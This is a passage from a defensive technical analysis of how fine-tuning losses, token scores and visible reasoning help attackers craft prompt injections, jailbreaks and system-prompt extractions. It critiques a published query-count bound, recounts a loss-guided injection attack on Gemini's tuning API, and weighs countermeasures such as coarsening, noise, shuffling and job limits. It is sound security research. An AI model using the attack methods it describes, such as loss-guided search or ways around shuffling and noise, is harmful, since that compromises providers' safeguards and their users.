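$$I(Z;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid Z)$$

Here *H*(*T*) is the attacker's uncertainty about *T* before the response, and *H*(*T* | *Z*) is the average uncertainty after it, both in bits. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty, and a response that settles it reveals the whole bit. A response that points to the right answer 75% of the time reveals 0.19 bits, and one that does so 55.9% of the time reveals about 0.01 bits.

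Token scores can reveal more than text because they retain details that don't affect the answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the scores of a moderate number of top tokens carried information about input details that did not affect the model's yes-or-no answer.

*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), published by Kaneko and Baldwin's university, MBZUAI, describes leakage as a budget. The most an attacker can learn in an hour is the number of bits leaked per query multiplied by the number of queries allowed per hour. A provider could lower that maximum by disclosing less or allowing fewer queries.

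### The bound and its proof

Kaneko and Baldwin state that an attacker who accepts an error rate of $\varepsilon$ needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}}$$

queries, where $I_{\max}$ is the leakage from the most revealing prompt he could send. For a 1% error rate the numerator is 6.64, so 0.01 bits per query would require 665 queries, 0.1 bits would require 67, and 0.5 bits would require 14.

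The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how often someone can guess correctly while still uncertain. To reduce the error rate to $\varepsilon$, the attacker has to remove most of their initial uncertainty about *T*. On average, each query removes at most $I_{\max}$ bits, so *N* queries remove at most $N I_{\max}$ bits. Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that $N I_{\max}$ must be at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$.

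That last step fails for a yes-or-no target. The attacker starts with at most one bit of uncertainty, so he can never need to learn 6.64 bits. If a response gives the answer outright, one query is enough, whereas the formula demands seven. For equally likely answers, Fano's inequality supports only

$$N \ge \frac{1 - h(\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}}$$

where $h(\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability $\varepsilon$. At a 1% error rate the numerator is 0.92.

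| Bits per query | Minimum by the published formula | Minimum that the proof supports for a yes-or-no target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 665 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 67 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 2 |

The true requirement can lie between the two columns. Suppose each response independently points to the right answer 55.9% of the time, which is the 0.01-bit case. Taking the majority of about 385 responses reduces the error rate to 1%. An attacker who stops as soon as one answer leads the other by 20 needs only about 170 responses on average. This stopping rule is a sequential probability ratio test, which Kaneko and Baldwin use to argue that an attacker can come close to their bound. In this example, it needs about a quarter of the minimum number of queries given by the bound.

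The formula is more reliable when the target has many possible values, such as a hidden system prompt. For *K* equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin derive

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I(Z;T)}$$

on the assumption that responses are independent of one another once *T* is fixed. At a 1% error rate, this implies the simpler formula only if *K* is at least 211. For long secrets the simpler formula is far too low. A random 20-digit number contains about 66 bits, so recovering it at 0.1 bits per query takes at least 648 queries, compared with 67 by the simpler formula. A provider should therefore use the version that includes *K* for hidden text and should not use the published minimum for yes-or-no targets.

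Kaneko and Baldwin are also inconsistent about how the number of queries grows as the attacker demands more accuracy. In their abstract, a modest increase in disclosure changes this growth from quadratic to logarithmic. In their introduction, however, an attacker without disclosure needs about $1/\varepsilon$ queries, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, and that growth is not quadratic. They prove neither the quadratic nor the $1/\varepsilon$ rate. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would multiply the number of queries by 100 under quadratic growth, by 10 under $1/\varepsilon$, and by 1.5 under logarithmic growth. Blind repetition can already give logarithmic growth. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker needs 459 attempts for a 99% chance of success and 688 for 99.9%.

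### Attacks under four disclosure settings

The experiments covered GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. Only GPT-4o mini is a closed-weight model. (Kaneko and Baldwin also count DeepSeek-R1 as one, although its developer has published the weights.) The attacks had three goals:

- extracting a developer's hidden system prompt
- jailbreaking the model
- recovering an article that the researchers had trained the model to forget

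For hidden prompts and forgotten articles, an attack succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the original. A jailbreak succeeded if OpenAI's moderation service flagged the response as harmful. The researchers stopped each attack after 2,000 queries.

The study compared answer text alone, text with token scores, text with visible reasoning, and text with both. Two of the three attack methods were adaptive, meaning they used earlier responses to choose the next query. One was a gradient-free version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and the other was PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request. The third method paraphrased the original request until a version worked, without learning from the responses.

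For each model, the researchers plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. The slopes ranged from −1.03 to −0.97 for the adaptive attacks and from −0.32 to 0.26 for paraphrasing, as one would expect if the extra signals help only attackers who use them. A provider therefore can't estimate a signal's risk by testing it with a fixed list of prompts.

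A slope of −1 confirms only that the number of queries is proportional to 1/*I*. An attack that always took ten times the minimum would have the same slope, so the slope can't confirm the numerator. Kaneko and Baldwin report that no adaptive attack fell below their predicted line, but they don't give the error rate they used to draw it, so readers can't check how close the attacks came to the minimum.

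The size of the saving is also uncertain because the paper's figures differ. The abstract gives a drop from about a thousand queries to a few dozen, while the results section gives a reduction of roughly one order of magnitude when the attacker sees both extra signals. The conclusion gives a drop in the median jailbreak from thousands of queries to tens, but the experiment limited each attack to 2,000 queries, so it could not have measured a median of several thousand.

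Some of the benefit of token scores depends on the choice of attack. The token-swapping method compares how likely the model is to comply or refuse. Without scores, it estimated these probabilities by sampling answers, which took extra queries. Other text-only attacks need far fewer than a thousand queries. Zhang and colleagues' comparison attack averaged only about six on GPT-4 Turbo, although it started from a strong handwritten prompt.

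A provider also can't always withhold the reasoning. GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models produced theirs because the researchers told them to think step by step, and any customer of a text-only interface can do the same. Token scores are easier to remove, although *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that the interfaces for GPT-4 and Gemini return them for up to 20 tokens.

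Kaneko and Baldwin also found that attacks needed more queries when the models' answers were less random. They tested this by lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and, separately, by restricting sampling to the most likely tokens. But *Spore* (2026), which describes an attack on private data in an assistant's memory, reports no clear effect of temperature on the expected number of queries. The two studies used different attacks, so a provider would have to test a lower temperature against each attack it is concerned about.

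### Why low measured leakage does not guarantee safety

The researchers could not calculate the mutual information exactly because that would require the probability of every possible response. Instead, they trained a small network on top of RoBERTa, an older language model, to tell which responses went with which outcomes. They used its performance to calculate three estimates, each designed to stay below the true value, and took the highest.

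The leakage estimate is described as conservative, but if it is too low, a provider will overestimate how many queries an attack needs. If the estimate is 0.01 bits and the true leakage is 0.05 bits, the published formula gives 665 queries instead of 133. A safety margin needs an upper limit on leakage, and one network's failure to find a pattern doesn't show that a better network would also fail. The estimate isn't a strict lower bound either, because choosing the highest of three noisy estimates can push the result above the true value.

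Two of the estimates, MINE and NWJ, become erratic when the true information is large. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) shows that their variance can grow exponentially with it. The third, InfoNCE, can't exceed the logarithm of the number of examples in a training batch, which is five bits for the batches of 32 used here. These problems matter little for a yes-or-no target, which can leak at most one bit, but a response that quotes a hidden prompt can reveal far more than five bits. There are also methods for estimating an upper limit, but *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) reports large errors in one of them when batches were too small.

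More fundamentally, the bound describes an attacker who wants to learn a fixed fact, whereas a jailbreaker wants to find a prompt that works. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) separates these two kinds of adversary. In the jailbreak experiment, *T* indicates whether a prompt succeeded, so it can change with every prompt. An attacker who is certain that a prompt failed knows the value of *T* but still has no working prompt.

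Early in a hard search, when a loss is most useful, every candidate fails. The success flag is then always "no", so there is no uncertainty about it for a response to remove, and the mutual information between the two is zero. A provider that measured only information about success could therefore conclude that a very helpful loss leaks nothing.

If the success flag refers to the response that the attacker has just received, token scores can't add any information about it, because the moderation service works out the flag from the response text. Yet Kaneko and Baldwin report that token scores or reasoning increased the leakage by about half a bit per query. Those signals may have made the flag easier for their network to predict, or they may have meant the outcome of a later query. Their definition doesn't make this clear. The number of queries that the attacks needed is better evidence than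 the estimated bits, because it doesn't depend on how one defines or estimates *T*.

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) analyses the search problem directly, for classifiers. In its analysis, the minimum number of queries an attack needs depends on the attacker's uncertainty about the decision boundary, which separates inputs that the classifier labels differently. That boundary is closer to what a jailbreaker or prompt injector has to learn, but applying the analysis to a language model would require describing how the boundary might vary across an enormous number of possible prompts.

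Liu and colleagues derive the kind of limit a provider needs, a minimum number of queries, though for the extraction of training data. Under their definition, an attacker must make at least $2^b$ queries on average before the model reproduces a protected passage. To estimate *b*, they feed the passage to the model and record how highly it ranks each correct next token. A token ranked fourth has a probability of at most one quarter, however the attacker adjusts the sampling. If a three-token passage has ranks of 1, 2 and 4, the chance of producing it in one attempt is at most 1 in 8, so *b* is 3 and the attacker needs at least eight attempts on average.

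This limit assumes that the text preceding the passage is the best prompt for extracting it. Liu and colleagues found that an optimised prompt barely did better than 50 tokens of the original text, which supports the assumption for memorised passages. The assumption would fail for a prompt injection, where the attacker searches for a prompt that raises the rank of an unlikely answer.

They also prove that preventing outsiders from inferring what was in the training data does not prevent extraction. A model might easily reproduce a famous paragraph whether or not its training data included a particular copy, so the output would reveal little about that copy but still infringe the paragraph's copyright. A provider that wants to limit harmful outputs has to measure how often attackers obtain them, even if it measures little leaked information.

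### A measurement for training losses

Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment could include a training loss as a fifth setting. Their network already combines log-probabilities with text and could take in a loss the same way. But if *T* were still the success flag, the result could again be close to zero even if the loss were useful.

It is better to measure how much the reported losses reveal about which of two candidate prompts has the lower true loss on the base model. A provider can calculate the true loss itself, so it could run a simulated search, collect pairs of candidates that differ by one token, put each pair in random order, and check how often the candidate with the lower reported loss also has the lower true loss. If this happens 60% of the time, each pair of reported losses reveals at least 0.03 bits about the ranking. The minimum rises to 0.19 bits at 75% and 0.53 bits at 90%. Each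 pair may reveal more, because the size of the gap between the two losses may also indicate how reliable the ranking is.

The provider also has to count losses rather than jobs. The 1,000 losses from one job in the attack on Gemini form 500 separate pairs. At 0.19 bits per pair, that job would reveal roughly 94 bits of information about which candidate in each pair was better.

To measure how many queries the loss saves, the provider could run the same search with the reported loss, the exact loss, random scores and answer text alone, and record how many jobs, losses and ordinary queries each version needs to reach a given success rate. The savings can't be worked out from a figure in bits, even an accurate one, because much of the information concerns candidates that the search discards.

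Labunets and colleagues compared the success rates of searches using real losses and random scores after equal numbers of rounds, but the difference doesn't show how many queries the real losses save. On Gemini 1.0 Pro, the random search might never reach the success rate of the search with real losses. In such a case, a provider would learn more by comparing success rates at several query limits than by looking for a single ratio.

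## Choosing which training signals to withhold or coarsen

A provider can make its training loss less useful to attackers by changing how jobs run, reporting the loss less precisely, or restricting who may see it. At best, these measures force attackers to search without the loss. On Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Flash, that would have lowered the attack success rate by about 21 percentage points, to 61.3% and 43.8% respectively. The provider has to weigh a benefit of roughly that size against what honest developers lose.

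### Google's fix and the dispute over its cost

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the attack on 18 November 2024. An early version of their paper, *Computing Optimization-Based Prompt Injections Against Closed-Weights Models By Misusing a Fine-Tuning API* (2025), came out on 16 January. On 28 March, Android Authority's *Gemini hackers are using its own tools against it* (2025) reported that Google had not responded directly to the technique and had pointed to its existing safeguards against prompt injection.

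In early April, about four and a half months after the disclosure, Google set a minimum learning rate and a minimum batch size of 4 in the Gemini API, so that attackers "can no longer correlate the reported loss values to the individual inputs". (Google described the first change as "capping" the learning rate, which would normally mean setting an upper limit, but its stated aim was to rule out very small values.) Labunets and colleagues tried to recheck Vertex AI that month, but authorisation errors kept them from establishing whether Google had changed that service too.

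Before the researchers had reported anything to OpenAI, it introduced the minimum that interrupted their tests on GPT-4 models. They didn't know why, and the change may have had nothing to do with security.

Labunets and colleagues argue that restricting customers' settings is unlikely to work as a general defence, because it makes the service less useful to honest developers. They note that the recommended learning rate depends on the size of the dataset and that small rates often make training more stable. They add that fine-tuning is expensive to host, so losing customers could make the service uneconomic. They object mainly to these drawbacks, which leaves open how well the limits would hinder an attack. Google evidently found the drawbacks acceptable, and one of the researchers listed Google's change under "Impact" in a public comment on the paper.

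Google's decision doesn't settle the dispute, though. Its statement includes no figures on how much the new limits hurt developers, who worked under them for only about a month before tuning through the Gemini API ended.

The providers' advice to customers is better evidence. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends leaving the number of epochs, the learning rate and the batch size unset at first, and adjusting them only if the results are poor. Google Cloud also recommends keeping the defaults for a first job, and the sample code in its *Fine-tune Gemini using custom settings for advanced use cases* marks manual settings as "Advanced use only". Moderate limits would therefore make little difference to most developers, and would mainly affect those who need unusual settings after a disappointing first job.

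### A minimum learning rate

The attack on Gemini used learning rates so small that the fine-tuning job left the model unchanged. If the provider sets a minimum learning rate, every job trains the model, so most of the reported losses come from a changed copy instead of the base model.

A minimum learning rate stops developers from using the lowest rates, which providers recommend as a remedy for overfitting. OpenAI also says that a smaller learning-rate multiplier can make training slower but more stable. The effect on developers depends on where the provider sets the minimum. The rates used in the attack were far too small to train a useful model, so developers lose nothing if those rates are banned. But a minimum just above them would barely hinder the attack either.

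In the earlier example of drift, 500 training steps at an ordinary learning rate lowered the loss by 5. With a minimum at one hundredth of that rate, the drift would be about 0.05, too little to hide a difference of 0.6 between two prompts. With a minimum at one tenth, it would be about 0.5, almost as large as that difference. An honest developer may well want to train at a tenth of the usual rate, so a minimum high enough to be effective can interfere with legitimate training.

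Google seems to have accepted some of this drawback. According to Labunets and colleagues, the new minimum learning rate was 0.001, and the sample job in Google's *Fine-tuning tutorial* uses that rate. A developer who copied the sample and then saw overfitting could no longer lower the rate, although training for fewer epochs might have helped.

The right minimum for the learning-rate setting differs between services. In April 2025, Labunets and colleagues listed a minimum of 0.1 for Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock, a hundred times Google's figure, but the two numbers aren't comparable if one is a direct rate and the other multiplies a hidden rate. A provider should therefore choose its minimum by measuring how far the loss drifts during a fine-tuning job, especially with LoRA, because its steps can change the model so little.

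Even a high minimum doesn't protect the first loss in a job, because the service computes it before any update. An attacker who relied on first losses would get only one per job. The original attack used 90,000 losses per case, so it would need 90,000 jobs, which would take 625 days if they ran one after another at ten minutes each. Jobs can run in parallel, and a search with fewer candidates would need fewer losses, so the provider would still want to limit the number of jobs. It could also leave the first few losses out of its report, though developers would then lose the start of their loss curve.

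Drift also tends to lower the losses in a fairly regular way over the job, so a minimum that produces a drift of 0.5 may hide less than random errors of that size would.

### A larger minimum batch

Suppose two candidate prompts have losses of 16.2 and 15.6. The second makes the target answer about 1.8 times as likely. With a batch size of one, the service reports both losses, and the attacker keeps the second prompt.

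With a batch of four, the service reports the average loss over the candidate and three other examples. If those three have losses of 16.0 each, the averages are 16.05 and 15.90, and the difference shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15. Reporting the sum of the four losses instead would leave the difference at 0.6.

The Gemini API reported the loss to five decimal places, so a difference of 0.15 is still easy to see. Averaging protects mainly by mixing the examples. If all four are new candidates, the attacker can't tell from a low average which one lowered it. However, the customer supplies the whole batch, so averaging does not guarantee that the attacker can learn nothing about a single example from the reported loss.

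A minimum batch size of four would give developers fewer updates from the same data. The job in Google's tutorial trains on 15 examples in batches of two for five epochs, which makes about 38 updates, and batches of four would cut this to about 19. This could make the finished model better or worse. Microsoft Azure says larger batches mean less frequent updates with lower variance, and OpenAI says they slow training but may give more stable results. A developer with thousands of examples would hardly notice the minimum, while one with ten examples would get only two or three updates per epoch and might need more epochs. Developers would also lose an easy way to find a faulty example by its unusually high loss.

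Google changed the training itself, but a provider could get a similar effect by changing only how it reports the loss. It could allow a batch size of one and report the average loss over every four steps. This would leave developers in control of the training.

### A fresh shuffle for each job

If the service reshuffled the examples for each job, an attacker could no longer work out the order once and reuse it, as attackers could on the Gemini API.

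Honest developers would lose some repeatability. The order of the examples affects the finished model, so a developer who reruns a job to test one changed setting wants everything else to stay the same. A provider could preserve most of this repeatability by calculating the order from a secret key and the content of the uploaded file, so that the order changes whenever the file does and otherwise stays the same. A developer could then compare two learning rates on one dataset using the same order, while an attacker who changes the candidates from job to job would get a new order each time. If customers can choose a seed, the service could combine it with the secret key.

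Labunets and colleagues expect that an attacker could get around a completely random shuffle by testing one candidate per job, or by repeating each candidate a different number of times within a job so that the number of equal losses identifies it. Both methods reduce the number of candidates each job can test. With the second, an attacker could distinguish about 44 candidates in a job of 1,000 examples, instead of 1,000. The slowdown might still be modest, because in their simulation on an open model, a search with 125 candidates per round worked well. A fresh shuffle is easy to add and worth having, but it can't be the only defence.

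### Rounding

If the service rounds the loss it reports to whole numbers, 16.2 and 15.6 both become 16, so the attacker can't tell which prompt is better. Repeating the job doesn't help, because the service returns 16 every time. A developer whose loss falls from 16 to 5 during training can still see the improvement.

The right precision depends on the scale of the loss. Rounding to whole numbers would turn the sample validation loss in OpenAI's guide, 0.134, into zero. If the service reports the loss per token, rounding to the nearest 0.1 is about as coarse as rounding a ten-token answer's total loss to the nearest whole number. A provider should therefore compare the rounding step with the loss differences that guide an attacker's search, instead of fixing a number of decimal places.

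The two-prompt example overstates how well rounding works, because an attacker can test many candidates at once. Suppose a job tests 1,000 candidates whose losses are normally distributed with a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The attacker picks the candidate with the lowest reported figure, choosing at random if several share it because of rounding or because they were in the same batch. The table shows how far below 16 the true loss of the chosen candidate would be on average.

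| What the service reports | Average improvement in true loss | Share of the improvement with exact losses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact losses | 1.94 | 100% |
| Losses rounded to whole numbers | 1.69 | 87% |
| Averages over random batches of four | 0.85 | 43% |
| The same averages, rounded to whole numbers | 0.62 | 32% |
| Losses with independent noise, standard deviation 2 | 0.56 | 29% |

Rounding does so little here because the best candidates have noticeably lower losses than the rest. About six of the 1,000 have losses below 14.5, which the service reports as 14. The attacker can't tell which of the six is best, but all of them are in the best 1%. To hide them, the provider would have to round far more coarsely, for instance to the nearest 5, and many legitimate jobs would then show no progress.

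The figures depend on the invented spread of the losses and would change if the mean were closer to a rounding boundary. They also assume the attacker doesn't adapt to the restriction, so they probably overstate the protection. None of these measures reduces the improvement to zero, and a search repeats the choice in every round, so coarser reports would slow the search but might not stop it.

### Added noise

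A service could also add a random number to each loss before reporting it. If this noise has a standard deviation of 2, single readings of 15.6 for one prompt and 16.2 for another are weak evidence that the first prompt really has the lower loss. An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging repeated readings of each prompt, but only if the service adds a new random number each time.

With *n* readings of each prompt, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For the true difference *d* to equal two standard errors, the attacker needs

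$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

readings of each. Here that is 8 × 4 / 0.36, or about 89 readings per prompt and 178 in total. Doubling the noise would raise the number fourfold.

Independent noise therefore works only if the provider also limits how many loss readings a customer can collect. Limiting the number of jobs alone might change little. If the attacker needed a separate job for every reading, a single comparison would take 178 jobs, or about 30 hours at ten minutes each. But if a job can contain the same example many times and each copy gets its own noise, one job can supply all 178 readings.

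The attacker also may not need to be sure about any single pair. Picking the lowest of 1,000 noisy losses would still give 29% of the improvement available with exact losses (last row of the table). Some choices would be bad, but the average gain over many rounds could be enough.

The alternative is noise that repeats for identical input. The service could calculate it from a secret key and the text of the example, so that 89 readings of one prompt would all contain the same error and averaging them would not remove it. The provider has to decide what counts as identical, because near-copies of a prompt would otherwise each get a different error. Repeating noise can also weaken a fresh shuffle, since equal inputs would still produce equal losses, which an attacker could use to identify his candidates. A provider that combines the two should limit how often one example may appear in a job,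 since few honest developers need dozens of copies.

Gemini's loss already contained a repeating error of this sort, the unknown amount *K*, but was still useful for guiding the attack. To prevent this, added noise would have to disturb the ranking considerably more than *K* did.

Noise hinders developers more in short jobs than in long ones. Averaging 50 steps reduces independent noise from 2 to about 0.28, so the trend in a long job remains clear. In a job of ten steps, even the average of the whole curve would have an error of about 0.63, and the developer could easily mistake chance for progress. Noise also makes it harder to recognise an erratic loss.

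### Delayed and summary-only curves

Google Cloud updates its training metrics in real time, so a developer can cancel a failing job early. If the service withheld these metrics until the job finished, developers would lose this option and might pay for more failed jobs. The delay would barely hinder an attacker, who needs the losses from the whole job before choosing the next candidates.

Delaying the loss curve hinders an attacker only if the delay continues after the training job has ended. A day's delay would then slow the attack as much as a day in a queue. An honest developer would be less affected, since he could test the finished model immediately and look at the curve later. The attacker can't learn much from testing his copy, because it behaves like the base model. A long delay is therefore one of the few measures that hinder an attacker much more than they hinder most developers.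 It fails against an attacker who is patient, or who runs many searches in parallel and doesn't mind when they finish.

A summary reduces the number of figures as well as their precision. Suppose the service divides every job into 20 equal parts and reports the average loss in each. A job with 1,000 steps then returns 20 numbers instead of 1,000, and a difference of 0.6 in one example's loss changes the average by only 0.012. Twenty points are enough to show a developer whether the loss fell, stayed flat or levelled off. The averages would hide erratic swings between steps, so the service might have to warn the developer when it detects them.

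This design is a problem for short jobs, because 20 points from a job with 20 examples are the 20 individual losses. Each point must therefore average a minimum number of examples, even if a small job then returns only one or two figures. The provider must also average over separate blocks of steps, because if it reported a running average at every step, the difference between consecutive figures could reveal individual losses.

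The restriction has to cover every metric that a job returns. Google Cloud's *Tuning API* says customers can supply a validation file with up to 256 examples, which the service uses to calculate metrics periodically during training. An average over 256 examples would reveal little about any one of them, but the provider would also need to set a minimum number of examples. If it restricted the training loss but still returned a precise validation loss for a very small file, an attacker could use that instead. Token accuracy changes in larger jumps than loss, so it is less useful to an attacker, but it needs the same check.

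### No loss, with evaluation of the finished model

A provider could return no loss and let customers judge the finished model by its answers. Google Cloud offers an optional evaluation, in preview, that runs automatically after tuning. The customer chooses the measure, such as exact agreement with a reference answer or a rating for fluency. OpenAI recommends setting aside test examples before training and using them to evaluate the model afterwards.

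Such scores are often closer to what a developer cares about than the loss is. A low loss on the training examples doesn't show that a customer-service model gives useful replies. Without loss values, though, the developer has no explanation for a bad result and might need several more paid jobs to find one. Saved checkpoints would help with overfitting, because testing the version from each epoch shows when the model began to get worse.

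The provider could also use the exact losses to diagnose each training job and report only one of a few standard messages, for example that the loss hardly fell, that it was erratic, or that the validation loss began to rise. With four possible messages, each job would reveal at most two bits, compared with 1,000 precise numbers in the original attack. An automatic diagnosis will sometimes be wrong, and experienced developers would probably miss having the loss curve.

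Evaluation can give attackers a new source of scores. From a measure that depends only on the model's text, an attacker learns roughly what he could already learn from the inference interface, but a measure that uses the probability of a reference answer would give him much of what the provider had withheld. Customers also need somewhere to run their tests. OpenAI says it will close its Evals platform on 30 November 2026, and it has a guide for customers who want to move their tests to Promptfoo, another testing tool.

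Hiding the training loss is also of limited use if the inference interface returns detailed log-probabilities for the same model. But log-probabilities that cover only the model's own answer or the few most likely tokens give an attacker less information than the training loss, which scores any answer the attacker uploads. A provider should compare the two interfaces before hiding the loss curve from developers, and restrict the more revealing one first.

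### Limits on jobs, customers and access

A limit on fine-tuning jobs must still let honest developers run the several jobs they need to find good settings. OpenAI suggests training once on all the examples and once on half of them to estimate how much additional data would improve the model, then changing the number of epochs by one or two if the results are disappointing. Following that advice takes a handful of jobs. With a limit of ten a month, a 90-job attack would take nine months from one account, while most small projects could continue as before. Companies that tune many models or test settings automatically would need a higher limit.

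An attacker can get around a monthly limit on jobs by opening more accounts. With a limit of ten, nine accounts could run all 90 jobs in one month. The limit also achieves little if the attacker can put more candidates into each job. The provider should count reported losses as well as jobs, and count both per payment method or organisation where it can. Scanning uploaded files for known attack phrases may catch careless attackers, but others can disguise their data.

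The provider could make extra accounts harder to get by requiring proof of identity, a business contract or an application for access. Newcomers, students and independent researchers would lose the most, and even a move to a business platform can deter people. When tuning disappeared from the Gemini API, Cristobal asked in the Google forum thread *Gemini API fine-tuning disabled?* whether it would return, because the billing system for Vertex AI, the remaining option, "seems scary". Vetting fails if an approved customer is dishonest or if someone breaks into that customer's account.

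Vetting could also make the other restrictions less burdensome. A provider could show coarse loss curves to everyone and exact losses only to customers who explain why they need them, such as auditors or teams with very small datasets. This seems better than using vetting to decide who may tune a model, since most developers can manage without exact losses.

The last option is to offer no fine-tuning, as OpenAI plans for its own platform from January 2027. This removes access to the training loss and prevents customers from tuning away a model's refusals, but developers lose the service. Attackers can still use the inference interface or compute their attack texts on another model. Closing the service only to prevent loss-guided attacks would be hard to justify, although a provider may have other reasons.

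### Which restrictions to combine

The attack relies on reported losses, which a provider can coarsen without changing the training settings. This would avoid the objection that Labunets and colleagues raise, which concerns control over those settings. Google's solution restricted how customers could train. If Google had instead averaged the reported loss over many examples, developers could still have chosen a small batch or a low learning rate, but their loss curves would have been less detailed.

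Most services could sensibly start with a summary curve that has a minimum number of examples behind each point, a fresh shuffle, and a generous limit on jobs and losses. The summary removes most of the detail that the attack used, and the limit makes it harder to recover that detail by repeating jobs. The provider could then set the minimum learning rate low enough that few developers would notice it. Once the service has averaged the losses, rounding them adds a little protection with almost no downside. Noise is harder to get right, and a provider that already reports summaries may not need it.

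The choice also depends on the model. If an attack that doesn't use the loss already succeeds most of the time, as on Gemini 2.0 Flash, hiding the loss can't achieve much. Making the model itself more resistant would probably prevent more attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) says this significantly improved Gemini's protection during tool use. The training loss matters more on a model that resists simple injections, because an attacker has more to gain from a precise score.

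## Testing the restrictions and defending where signals remain

To test a restriction on its training loss, a provider has to run the attack search itself, using the loss as customers now see it. Sending the model known attack texts won't show whether the restriction works, because those texts work as well as before. The restriction affects only what an attacker can compute in future.

### Ranking candidates before and after

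The quickest check compares how often the reported losses rank pairs of candidates correctly with and without the restriction. Even if the restriction brings this rate close to guessing, an attacker can still benefit, because he needs only one good candidate. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, noise with a standard deviation of 2 leaves only 59% of pairs in the right order, but an attacker who picks the lowest reported loss still gets 29% of the improvement available with exact losses.

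The provider should therefore also measure the share of the available improvement that the attacker keeps:

$$G = \frac{\bar{L} - L_{\text{chosen}}}{\bar{L} - L_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the average true loss of the candidates, $L_{\text{chosen}}$ is the true loss of the candidate with the lowest reported loss, and $L_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest true loss of any candidate. *G* is 1 if the reported losses are exact and averages 0 if they are random. The provider should measure *G* early and late in a search, because rounding or noise hides more when the candidates' losses are close together.

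### Running the whole search

A low *G* doesn't guarantee that attacks fail, since small gains add up over many rounds. The provider therefore has to run complete searches with the unrestricted loss, the restricted loss and random scores. The difference in results between the last two shows how much the restricted loss still helps the attacker.

The search with the unrestricted loss shows whether the test can detect anything. If that search does no better on a model than one guided by random scores, the restricted loss will look harmless there even if the restriction is ineffective. This might happen with Gemini 2.0 Flash, because random substitution already worked so well on it.

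Forty cases, as in the original experiment, would be too few. With success rates near 60% and different cases for each search, the difference between two searches would have a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, as large as the effect the restriction is meant to remove. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 740 cases per search, or about 310 if both searches use the same cases and their results differ in a fifth of them. At the original 90,000 losses per case, each loss-guided search would need about 28 million loss calculations for 310 cases. Using 125 candidates per round instead of 1,000 would cut this to 3.5 million.

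The provider should also score the final texts on fresh answers, since a text can score well in one round by chance. People should read a sample of the successes.

The provider should decide what counts as failure before it sees any results. One reasonable rule is that the restriction fails if a search guided by the restricted loss beats one guided by random scores by more than five points, at any number of jobs and accounts that a real attacker could plausibly afford. Under this rule, a measured advantage of two points with a margin of error of six would be inconclusive, and the provider would need to test more cases before calling the restriction effective.

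### Letting testers adapt

Almost any restriction will look effective if testers run only the published attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

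Two of the defences add to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The participants in a competition, who numbered over 500, also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

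People testing a restricted loss should know exactly how the restriction works, apart from any secret keys. They should be free to combine repeated readings, use every other metric the service returns, and spread their work over several accounts. If any of these approaches succeeds, the restriction has failed.

Testers should also keep the original search in the test. When Shi and colleagues tested eight defences for Gemini 2.0 with three attacks each, attacks computed against the defended model did at least as well as those computed against the undefended one in 16 of the 24 combinations, but worse in the other eight. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the search a noisy score to follow without making the model much safer. If a provider adds noise to its loss, an adapted search could likewise fail because the testers designed it badly.

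The comparison should also include a search that uses only the model's answers. Shi and colleagues tested one such search, TAP, scoring each answer by how closely its text resembled the function call they wanted. TAP succeeded nearly 100% of the time in almost all their tests on an undefended Gemini 2.0, usually with fewer queries than the attacks guided by probabilities. If a text-only search does as well as one guided by the restricted loss, making the loss even coarser would burden developers for no benefit.

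Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, however long it takes. A limit on jobs or losses would always fail this test, since it only slows the attacker down. The delay is still useful when the provider controls how many jobs the attacker can run. The provider should report attack success rates at several budgets to show how much the restriction slows the attacker.

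### Measuring the harm to ordinary jobs

Developers may make worse decisions if a restriction changes only the reported loss. Comparing models from single jobs wouldn't reveal this harm, because the trained model stays the same. To measure it, the provider could show developers loss curves from jobs with known faults, some in full detail and some restricted, and count how often they identify the fault. It could also count how many paid jobs developers need to reach a given model quality.

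If the restriction changes training, as a minimum learning rate does, the provider can train on the same datasets with and without it and compare the models on held-out examples. The average can hide serious harm to a few customers. If one job in 20 loses 20 points of accuracy and the rest lose nothing, the average falls by only one point. The provider should look separately at small datasets and at the jobs that lost the most accuracy, and set a limit on these losses in advance as well.

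### OpenAI's test of hidden reasoning

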